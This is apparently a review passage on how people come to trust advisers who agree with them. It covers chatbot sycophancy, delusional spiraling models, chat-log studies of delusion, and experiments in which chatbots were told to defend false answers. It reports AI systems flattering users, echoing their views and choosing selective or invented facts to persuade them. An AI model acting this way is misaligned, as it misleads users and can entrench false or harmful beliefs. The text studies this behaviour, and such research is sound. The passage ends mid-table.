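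The claim that close advice makes people overconfident would be wrong if judges who received such advice from an adviser they didn't know was adaptive still stated probabilities that matched how often they were right. The claim would also be much weaker if people suspected chatbots of echoing them and discounted the chatbots' agreement, as readers did with the repeated bear report. Testing this requires real advice, known correct answers and confidence stated as a probability. Schultze and colleagues call for part of such a test, with real advice at many distances from the judge's estimate, including very small ones.

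## How do people come to trust an adviser who agrees with them?

People who never learn the correct answers tend to trust advisers who agree with them. This makes sense when the adviser answers independently, because two people who are usually right will usually agree. But an adviser whose answers depend on the person's own can gain trust by agreeing rather than by being right. Learning the correct answer after deciding, known as outcome feedback, helps people recognise a bad adviser, but it doesn't stop them from favouring one who agrees with them.

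### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Suppose a judge is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions and an independent adviser is right on a share b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree 54% of the time with an adviser who is right 60% of the time, 62% with one who is right 80% of the time, and 70% with one who is always right. The judge can therefore rank these advisers by how often they agree, without seeing any correct answers. The method works less well for less accurate judges, and a judge who is only guessing agrees with every adviser half the time.

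This ranking changes when an adviser repeats the judge's answers. The adviser described earlier, which repeated the judge's answer on half the questions, agreed with the judge 79% of the time, so a judge who equates agreement with accuracy would prefer it to an adviser who is never wrong.

Judges can estimate an adviser's accuracy better if they consider how sure they were of each answer instead of only counting agreements. If a judge is 90% sure and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, but if the judge was guessing, the disagreement is almost no evidence about the adviser's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people follow this rule, which they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. In the simplest version, a judge with confidence p gives the adviser a score of p for agreeing and 1 − p for disagreeing, then uses the average score as an estimate of the adviser's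 accuracy. At 90% confidence, the adviser scores 0.9 for agreeing and 0.1 for disagreeing, while at 50% the score is 0.5 either way.

### Advisers programmed to respond to the judge

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this idea in three experiments, posted as a preprint in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. All three used the dot-counting task, with the difficulty adjusted so that participants were right about 70% of the time before hearing advice. Only about half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Participants regularly rated the advisers, and the researchers measured each adviser's influence, meaning how much its advice changed participants' confidence.

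In the first experiment, the advisers answered independently. More accurate advisers had more influence on the 23 participants who received no feedback, but the difference in how these participants rated the advisers fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence that people can identify good advisers without feedback therefore comes mainly from how they used the advice.

The second experiment, which also had 46 participants, used adaptive advisers. After the participant answered, the computer determined whether the adviser would agree, with a probability that depended on whether the answer was right, so the researchers could vary accuracy and agreement separately. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant 80% of the time and the other 60%.

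The table shows how often each adviser agreed and how confident a judge who is right 70% of the time should be after hearing the advice.

| Adviser | Agrees when the judge is right | Agrees when the judge is wrong | Justified confidence after agreement | Justified confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, often disagrees | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
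| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 64% | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The confidence figures come from counting cases. Out of ten questions, the judge gets seven right and three wrong. The accurate adviser who often disagrees agrees with, on average, 5.5 of the right answers and 0.5 of the wrong ones, so when they agree, the judge is right 5.5 times out of 6, or 92%. The inaccurate adviser who often agrees backs 5.5 of the right answers and 2.5 of the wrong ones, so when they agree, the judge is right only 5.5 times out of 8, or 69%. This is just below the judge's overall accuracy of 70%, so the judge should be slightly less confident when this adviser agrees and more confident when the adviser disagrees. In their preprint, Pescetelli and Yeung call this adviser "anti-predictive".

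A chatbot could come close to this without anyone programming it to. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the judge is right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The chatbot answers the easy questions independently, with 80% accuracy, but repeats the judge's answer on the hard ones. It then agrees with about 87% of the judge's right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. Unless the judge can tell which questions are hard, the chatbot's agreement is almost no evidence that the judge is right.

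Participants without feedback rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still rated the more agreeable advisers higher. Pescetelli and Yeung note that a simple model of learning from correct answers doesn't predict this preference. They suggest that people may value agreement for its own sake.

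Accuracy and agreement each increased an adviser's influence, both with and without feedback. Agreement had a larger effect in the group without feedback, and accuracy had a larger effect in the group with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that feedback changes how people rate advisers than that it changes how far people follow their advice.

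Agreeable advisers also had more influence when they disagreed. This suggests that participants judged each adviser overall, rather than simply accepting welcome advice and rejecting the rest. A chatbot that repeats a user's answers on some questions may therefore gain influence on questions where it gives its own opinion, whether or not that opinion is sound.

### Agreement when the judge is confident

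The confidence rule can explain why an adviser's accuracy still affected their influence when judges got no feedback. Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 90% sure on half the questions and guessing on the other half. The two agreeable advisers in the second experiment would both agree with this judge 80% of the time overall, but the accurate one would agree with 89% of the judge's confident answers and the inaccurate one with 79%. A judge who pays more attention to agreement on confident answers could notice the difference.

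The third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly, with 48 participants in the final analysis. Its three advisers were all right 70% of the time and agreed with about 58% of the participant's answers. They differed only in which of the participant's right answers they supported:

- The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of those given with high confidence and 60% of those given with low confidence.
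- The "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, agreeing with 60% and 80%.
- The "unbiased" adviser agreed with 70% at every level of confidence.

For answers given with medium confidence, all three behaved identically, so the researchers compared the advisers' influence on those answers.

Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest and let it influence them most. Its lead over the unbiased adviser was statistically significant on both measures, but its lead over the anti-bias adviser could have been due to chance. The confidence rule also predicts that the anti-bias adviser would come last, but it did not. According to the preprint, the rule predicted participants' confidence after advice slightly better than counting agreements did. These results are stronger evidence that people use agreement to judge advisers than that confidence plays the exact role the rule gives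 it.

With feedback, participants instead rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing adviser lowest, although all three advisers were equally accurate. The anti-bias adviser was slightly more useful because it tended to confirm right answers when participants were unsure of them. Participants who learned the outcomes seem to have noticed this.

People appear to judge machines in a similar way. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomized experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its performance. When participants had no information about the model's accuracy, how much they relied on it depended on how often it agreed with them on questions where they felt confident. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

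### Choosing whom to ask

Outside the laboratory, people can also choose their adviser. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied this choice in nine experiments. Participants first got to know advisers who differed in accuracy, in how often they agreed with the participant, or in both, and then chose whom to hear from. Participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose an accurate adviser over one who often agreed with them. Without feedback, preferences varied widely from person to person.

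Even a modest preference for agreement could have large effects if it builds on itself. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated two groups of decision-makers who repeatedly judged whether an event was of type A or type B. One group initially expected more As and the other more Bs. After each decision, each decision-maker heard another member's opinion and adjusted its trust in that member. Without feedback, they came to trust members who shared their bias.

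Later in the simulation, members could also revise their expectations. Both groups' biases faded even without feedback when members chose advisers at random and did not discount less trusted opinions, but the biases could become extreme when members chose advisers they trusted and seldom learned the correct answer. The simulation shows that the trust rule is enough to produce such a split, but not how often it happens among real people, who have other reasons to listen to each other.

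### Chatbots with good and bad records

A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which may make a bad adviser harder to recognise. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps giving them wrong answers.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers measured how often participants adopted the adviser's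 answer in that last conversation.

The researchers assigned each chatbot an answer to defend and told it to be as persuasive as possible, even if that meant saying false things. The chatbots abandoned their assigned answer in only 4% of conversations, so the experiments show how people learn about a chatbot's accuracy, but not how they respond to one that moves toward their view.

The table shows the results for the first three experiments, which used GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI.

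| Experiment and final question | Outcome feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

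Participants who received feedback relied much less on a chatbot that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference, and in the third experiment the chatbot that had always been wrong was, if anything, more persuasive. The third experiment provides the stronger comparison because it randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not, while the first two were run at different times.

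Feedback did not fully protect participants who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% of them adopted the answer of a chatbot they had just seen fail four times in a row. They had noticed the failures, since they rated this chatbot much less reliable than the others. But they could not tell whether it had made mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

The design of Jones and colleagues' study probably explains why its results without feedback seem to conflict with Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the answers. Every chatbot agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, so participants couldn't judge its accuracy by how often it agreed. They couldn't rely on their own confidence either, because the researchers chose questions that participants had answered confidently,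 half of them correctly and half incorrectly.

The questions were also unusually hard, and participants got only 49% of them right. Someone who does no better than chance agrees with an independent adviser about half the time, however good the adviser is. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, participants were right about 70% of the time, which makes agreement a far better guide to the adviser's accuracy. People may therefore be better at spotting a bad chatbot on topics they know something about than these results suggest.

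Even without feedback, some participants resisted false claims, but this did not make them distrust the chatbot. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, chatbots that argued against the participant's answer persuaded the participant 81% of the time when defending the truth and 48% of the time when defending a falsehood. Yet participants who had heard only falsehoods were no harder to persuade in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

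### Flattery and human advisers

Jones and colleagues also examined which features of a conversation predicted that the participant would be persuaded. They had a language model label all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for features such as flattery, mathematical argument and appeals to authority. When a chatbot disagreed with the participant, the odds of persuasion were about 1.8 times as high if the conversation included flattery, after accounting for several other features. That is the difference between a 50% chance of persuasion and a chance of about 65%.

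The chatbot might have flattered participants who were already starting to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the chatbot's first message and took into account how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was then the only feature that predicted persuasion, with an odds ratio of about 2.5. But the researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so this result does not establish that flattery caused the persuasion.

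The chatbots also flattered participants more when defending the participants' own answers. In everyday use, agreement and praise may therefore often come together, which makes it hard to know which of them leads users to trust a chatbot. Flattery also varied by model, appearing in 40% of conversations with GPT-4.5 and 8% of those with GPT-5 on the same questions.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants who also had to defend an assigned answer. All the judges received outcome feedback. Across the five conversations, they ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record clearly helped only the chatbot. In the last conversation, judges adopted the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right in half the earlier conversations. For human advisers,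 the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This gap does not necessarily mean that people trust machines more than humans, because judges may have found the chatbot's arguments better. The human advisers were not experts, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. The researchers also did not tell judges which kind of adviser they had. Almost all of those talking to a chatbot recognised it, but those talking to a human could only guess.

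The adviser's record mattered mostly when it was bad. When a chatbot disagreed with judges in their first conversation, before it had any record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. A chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore not need to earn much trust, but agreeing could help it keep the trust it starts with. These experiments could not test this because they kept the amount of agreement constant.

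### How adaptation hides a bad adviser

When advice is a numerical estimate, people have other ways to judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe some that Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested to explain how participants in their own study identified good advisers. One is to notice very poor guesses, since an adviser who dates the signing of the United States Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it.

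An adaptive adviser can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose its blind estimate is 1450, the judge says 1780, and its adaptation weight is 0.8. It will answer 1714, which is wrong by 73 years but no longer absurd. The judge doesn't see an obvious warning and may carry the undeserved trust into the next question.

Outcome feedback would expose the error in that answer, but it can't always show whether an adviser is useful. If a judge and an adviser would each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right on their own, the adviser will still get 70% right if it repeats the judge's answer half the time or every time. A judge who learns every correct answer but tracks only each adviser's overall score will therefore rate all three advisers equally.

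To tell the three advisers apart, the judge has to look at the questions the judge got wrong. The independent adviser is right on 70% of these, the one that repeats the judge's answer half the time on 35%, and the one that always repeats it on none. The adviser that always repeats is easy to spot because it never disagrees. The other two are harder to distinguish over ten questions, because the judge makes only about three mistakes. The independent adviser would correct about two of them and the partly repeating adviser about one, and that difference could easily be due to luck.

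Participants with feedback in Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment seemed to notice that some equally accurate advisers were more useful than others. But they met each adviser 120 times and learned the outcome within seconds. People who ask a chatbot about their career or diet may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and even then they may not know whether the advice caused the result.

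## What happens when judge and adviser go back and forth many times?

A judge and an adaptive adviser who keep exchanging estimates usually converge, often on a number close to the judge's first estimate. If each moves only part of the way toward the other, their estimates stay within the range they started with. But a judge who treats every reply as new evidence can become almost certain of a wrong estimate.

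### Where the estimates settle

In the running example, the judge starts at 80, the adviser's blind estimate is 120 and the true value is 110. Suppose they talk for several rounds. In each round, the adviser moves 60% of the way from its last estimate to the judge's (λ = 0.6), and the judge then moves 30% of the way toward the adviser's new estimate (w = 0.3).

| Round | Adviser's estimate | Judge's estimate | Gap |
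|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 96 | 84.8 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 0.9 |
| After many rounds | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0 |

The adviser's move leaves a share 1 − λ of the gap, and the judge's move leaves a share 1 − w of that, so each round multiplies the gap by

(1 − λ)(1 − w) = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The judge moves 4.8 in the first round, and each later move is 0.28 times the previous one. These steps add up to 4.8/(1 − 0.28), or about 6.7, which takes the judge from 80 to 86.7.

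In general, the judge covers a share w(1 − λ)/[1 − (1 − λ)(1 − w)] of the original distance. The denominator multiplies out to λ + w(1 − λ), so the weight of the judge's initial estimate in the final consensus is

judge's share = λ / [λ + w(1 − λ)]

Here that is 0.6/0.72, or 83%. Each side's starting estimate counts in proportion to how far the other side moves in a round. With this judge, the two starting estimates would count equally if the adviser's λ were about 0.23. The same principle holds in larger groups. According to *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), people who keep averaging their opinions normally settle on a weighted mean of their starting opinions, and the weights measure each person's "social power".

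More rounds recover little of the accuracy lost when the adviser moves toward the judge's estimate. If the judge and adviser each have a typical error of 10 and their errors are unrelated, the judge's error is 8.9 after one round and 8.5 after many. A single round with an adviser that kept to its blind estimate would reduce it to 7.6.

The gap between the two estimates would shrink by 72% per round whatever the true value was, but the judge may still feel that the conversation has settled the matter, since they are less than a point apart by the third round. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's perfect reasoners reach agreement because their replies reveal private evidence, whereas in this example neither the judge nor the adviser adds any evidence after the adviser's first answer.

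### What each side starts from

The result is very different if the adviser returns to its blind estimate of 120 every round and adapts from there. The judge then covers 12% of the remaining distance to 120 in each round. Their estimate rises to 84.8, then 89.0, then 92.7, passes the true value in the eleventh round and ends up at 120. This happens because the judge responds to the same opinion every round as if it were new, so their own initial estimate eventually has no influence.

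The judge can also hold on to their first estimate. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes Friedkin and Johnsen's standard model of this, in which every update pulls people partly back to their initial opinion. The table shows the extreme cases for the running example.

| Adviser starts each round from | Judge starts each round from | Adviser ends at | Judge ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
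| Its last estimate | Their last estimate | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Its blind estimate | Their last estimate | 120 | 120 |
| Its last estimate | Their initial estimate | 80 | 80 |
| Its blind estimate | Their initial estimate | 99.5 | 85.9 |

In the last row, the judge and adviser never agree. Agreement can also fail if both update at the same time. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) gives the general condition. In the simplest failure, each adopts the other's last number, so they swap 80 and 120 forever.

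λ and w are therefore not enough to predict a long conversation. A chatbot that works from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, could behave like either kind of adviser.

In all four cases, every estimate stays between 80 and 120. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* states this as a general property of averaging models, in which no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. Repeated averaging can keep a judge close to a bad estimate, but it can't explain how someone with a mild suspicion becomes convinced of it.

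### How a rational user can become certain of something false

Some chatbot users have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Researchers call this delusional spiraling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how it could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from what the chatbot tells them.

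The user wants to know which of two statements is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and expresses doubt the other 30%.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of one child's reaction to a vaccine. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
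3. The chatbot chooses what to mention. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

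A claim that favours one answer is 1.5 times as likely to come up if that answer is right as if it is wrong (0.6/0.4), so it multiplies the user's odds on that answer by 1.5. One misleading claim makes an undecided user 60% sure of the wrong answer, and two make them 69% sure. When misleading claims outnumber correct ones by twelve, the user is just over 99% sure of the wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues count reaching 99% as a catastrophic spiral.

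These rules also show where the loop takes hold. A user who gives the falsehood a probability p will state it with probability p, so the next claim supports it with probability

πp + 0.4(1 − π)

The first term comes from sycophantic replies and the second from honest ones. The false belief tends to grow when the total exceeds one half, which happens when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. If 80% of replies are sycophantic, this tipping point is 52.5%, and a single misleading claim pushes an undecided user past it. If half are sycophantic, the tipping point is 60%. If fewer than about 17% are sycophantic, there is no tipping point, because even a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood hears more claims for the truth than against it.

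Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. Almost no users became falsely certain with an honest chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one. Its replies contained no information about the truth, so users became sure of whichever answer they leaned toward early on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of users became falsely certain at a sycophancy rate of 80%. At a rate of 50%, the model's rules imply that about 31% would eventually become falsely certain.

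A chatbot that made random false claims also misled some users, but fewer at every rate. Its errors were unrelated to the user's opinion, so the user's belief did not feed back into the next reply. This comparison is the model's best evidence that the feedback loop does damage beyond that done by false information.

### A chatbot that tells only the truth, and a user who knows

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which of the two to mention. This reduced false certainty without eliminating it. At least one of the two facts supports the falsehood 64% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually find something true that encourages a mistaken user. Under the model's rules, about 15% of users would eventually become falsely certain if every reply were chosen this way, because they treat each fact as a random pick from the evidence.

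The researchers also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user estimates the sycophancy rate from the conversation while trying to work out the truth. Far fewer informed users became falsely certain, but false certainty was still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher sycophancy rates it became less common, because constant agreement is easy to detect. Informed users were more vulnerable to the chatbot that told only the truth than to the one that invented claims, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

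These remaining risks are small. If a user's beliefs about the chatbot are correct, they can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates they consider possible. In Konigsberg's version, the figure for informed users stayed below 0.2% at every rate, but each condition had at most 1,500 runs, which produced too few such cases to detect small differences. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a small increase in risk can affect many people because so many use chatbots.

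Users who know about the bias also still lack the information that the chatbot leaves out. An informed user who talks to a very sycophantic chatbot learns to ignore it, so their belief in the truth stays near 50%. Konigsberg then had each simulated user talk to another person, who took what the user said at face value. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, that person's belief in the truth was 9.8 percentage points lower after talking to a naive user than if the chatbot had been honest, and 9.4 points lower after talking to an informed one.

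Konigsberg concludes that informed users pass on a hidden bias, but a simpler explanation is that they have nothing to pass on. When the chatbot is fully sycophantic, about half of the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood, while the informed users are all undecided. The average belief is about 50% in both groups, so their listeners hear much the same mixture of evidence on average.

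### What the result depends on

The result depends most on the assumption that the user counts every reply as new, independent evidence. A user who recognised that the chatbot was returning their own opinion would have no reason to update. The naive user is "ideal" only in that they reason correctly from a false belief about the chatbot.

Other features of the model make spiraling easier. The user never consults another source, never forgets or reconsiders, and gives the twelfth supporting claim as much weight as the first. There are only two possible answers, so doubt about one always strengthens belief in the other. The sycophancy rate also stays fixed, however implausible the user's belief becomes. Chandra and colleagues use 50 to 70% as a rough estimate for leading models, based on 2025 research, but Huang and Zhang found that the rate at which newer models change their answers for a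 user varies widely.

Other models show what happens when some of these assumptions change. In one by Gallacher, which *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises, the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, and this speeds up the spiral. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, instead give the user a natural tendency to return to their ordinary belief. If H is the log odds of the false belief and the user has no prior leaning either way, the belief changes at the rate

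dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the push from the conversation. Its strength, a, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The second term is the pull back toward an undecided state. It grows quickly as the belief becomes more extreme, because sinh H is close to H when H is small and rises exponentially when H is large. A mild suspicion fades when a is below 2r and grows when a is above 2r, but it doesn't necessarily become certainty. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, for example, a user who leans toward the falsehood settles at about 84%.

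In this model, strong outside evidence can also reverse a false belief. Long conversations can therefore lead to certainty, a moderate false belief or no effect, depending on how people behave between replies. Neither group of researchers fitted its model to real conversations. Experiments such as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) have begun to test how agreeable replies affect people.

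### Nineteen people's conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They wanted to know whether user and chatbot reinforced each other, as Dohnány et al. had proposed, or whether the chatbots merely echoed beliefs that would have developed anyway. Many of the delusions concerned chatbot consciousness or pseudoscientific theories with mystical themes. A companion study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

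A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It marked 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as doing so. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, an effect that fades with time. They estimated the effect's strength and duration separately for four pathways: from person to chatbot, from chatbot to person, and from each side to its own later messages.

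The table's second column converts their estimates into the effect of one delusional message on the next message along that pathway. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced speaker sends before the effect falls by half. The last column gives the total influence of all earlier messages, averaged over the conversations.

| Pathway | Odds of delusion in the next message multiplied by | Half-life (messages) | Average accumulated influence (log odds) |
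|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to own later messages | 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

One delusional message from a typical participant raised the chance that the chatbot's next message would be delusional from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raised the chance for the person's next message from about 5% to 8%. The person's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded faster. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had the largest cumulative effect and remained detectable for 17 of its messages, compared with 4 for the person's influence on the chatbot.

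Mehta and colleagues compared this model with one that left out the chatbot's influence on the person. The full model fitted significantly better, which supports the idea of a loop. But with so many messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, and the estimated effect of a single chatbot message on the person was modest.

The chatbot's consistency with itself suggests that the chatbots in these conversations built on their last answer instead of returning to the answer they would have given a new user. This affects what the repeated-round model predicts. In the running example, the judge and a chatbot that builds on its last answer settle at 86.7, whereas a chatbot that returns to its original answer keeps pulling the judge toward 120.

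But the analysis shows only that earlier messages help predict later ones. If a conversation turns to the idea that the chatbot is conscious and stays on that topic, both sides will produce delusional messages for a while even if neither influences the other. The language model also labelled each message with the three previous ones as context, so its labels weren't fully independent. If those earlier messages made it more likely to call the next one delusional, the estimates would exaggerate how long influence lasts. For about a third of the users' messages that it labelled delusional, the majority of three human raters disagreed.

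The sample can't show how common such conversations are. Participants were recruited from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, or through media contacts, and they chose to donate their chats. The study had no comparison group of people who raised similar ideas with a chatbot and then dropped them. The 15.3% figure therefore describes only these 19 people. Estimating the risk to an ordinary user would require a random sample of users, including the many whose conversations were unremarkable. At least ten of the participants mainly used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so the estimates may not apply to current chatbots.

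### When an AI learns from people and then influences others

People can also influence an AI through its training data, and the AI can then influence people they have never met. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with a visual task. Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

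The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 judgments and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The same system was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when trained on the correct answers, so the problem came from the human judgments, which were right only 63% of the time.

When judgments are inconsistent, a system trained on them can turn a small bias into a large one. If 53% of the labels are "sad" but they are otherwise random, the faces contain no useful clues, so the best prediction is always "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the system on such labels, it answered "sad" every time. When they instead introduced a 3-point bias into otherwise correct labels, the system's bias stayed at 3 points.

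Fifty new participants then judged faces alone before working with the biased system for 300 trials. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the system's and could change theirs. When the two disagreed, participants switched about a third of the time. Their first answers also shifted, even though they gave these before seeing the system's. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone and 61.4% in the last block of trials. That is about three quarters of the way to the system's own rate, so the training amplified the bias and the participants then learned it.

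When other people took the system's place, the bias did not grow. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and participants who then worked with those people's answers showed no significant change. Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. In the last block, they chose "more sad" 55.3% of the time when they thought the biased system was a person, and 54.6% when they thought human answers came from an AI.

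An accurate AI can improve people's judgment in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of dots was moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated this by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. After working with a perfectly accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

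Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before seeing these images, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials; afterward, they did so in 38.2%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

The experiments did not test how long these changes last. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute in which people kept imitating a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it.

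Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but the face experiment included only one round of it. They did not train a second system on the judgments of people who had learned the bias, so the results don't show whether the bias would keep growing.

The process also differs from a loop within a conversation. The biased system had learned its bias from an earlier group and gave every participant the same answer, whatever they said, so its adaptation weight was 0. A user can remove a chatbot's adaptation by starting a new conversation and leaving out their own estimate, but a bias learned in training would remain because it is part of the blind estimate.

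## What have experiments with people and agreeable AI advisers found?

In most experiments, people who talk to a chatbot that sides with them end up more certain than people who talk to one that doesn't. It is less clear whether they also make worse decisions. In one study, people working with an ordinary chatbot rarely solved a puzzle and became slightly surer of their answers, most of which were wrong. In a larger study, an ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still drew people away from their first inclination and made their answers more accurate. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what researchers compared the chatbot with, how they instructed it and what they asked people to do.

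### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

A chatbot can mislead people through the examples it shows them, even if it never states an opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, works out what happens when a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot replies with examples that would be likely if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose a user is 70% sure of hypothesis A and thinks the only alternative is B. Examples of type X turn up 90% of the time if A is right and 30% of the time if B is right. Seeing X should raise the user's belief in A to 87.5%, and seeing anything else should lower it to 25%. If B is right and the chatbot picks its examples honestly, X appears 30% of the time, so the user's belief in A falls to 44% on average.

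A sycophantic chatbot picks examples to suit whichever hypothesis the user has just named. Consider a user who believes A is 70% likely and B is 30% likely, and names each hypothesis that often. If the chatbot shows example X 90% of the time when the user names A and 30% of the time when the user names B, X appears in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of cases, whichever hypothesis is true. The user's belief in A rises to 87.5% after seeing X and falls to 25% otherwise, so it averages 0.72 × 87.5% + 0.28 × 25% = 70%, the same as before. On average, users learn nothing from the examples because they appear as often as users already expected.

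Each user still updates on every example, and over a long exchange becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other. Of users who start out 70% sure of A, seven in ten would end up sure of A and three in ten sure of B, even if B is right. As in Chandra and colleagues' model, these users reason correctly, and their only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses which examples to show.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2". Participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in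 all.

The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both the narrow guess and the true rule, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. The sequence 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule. The table shows the results for four ways of choosing sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
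| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
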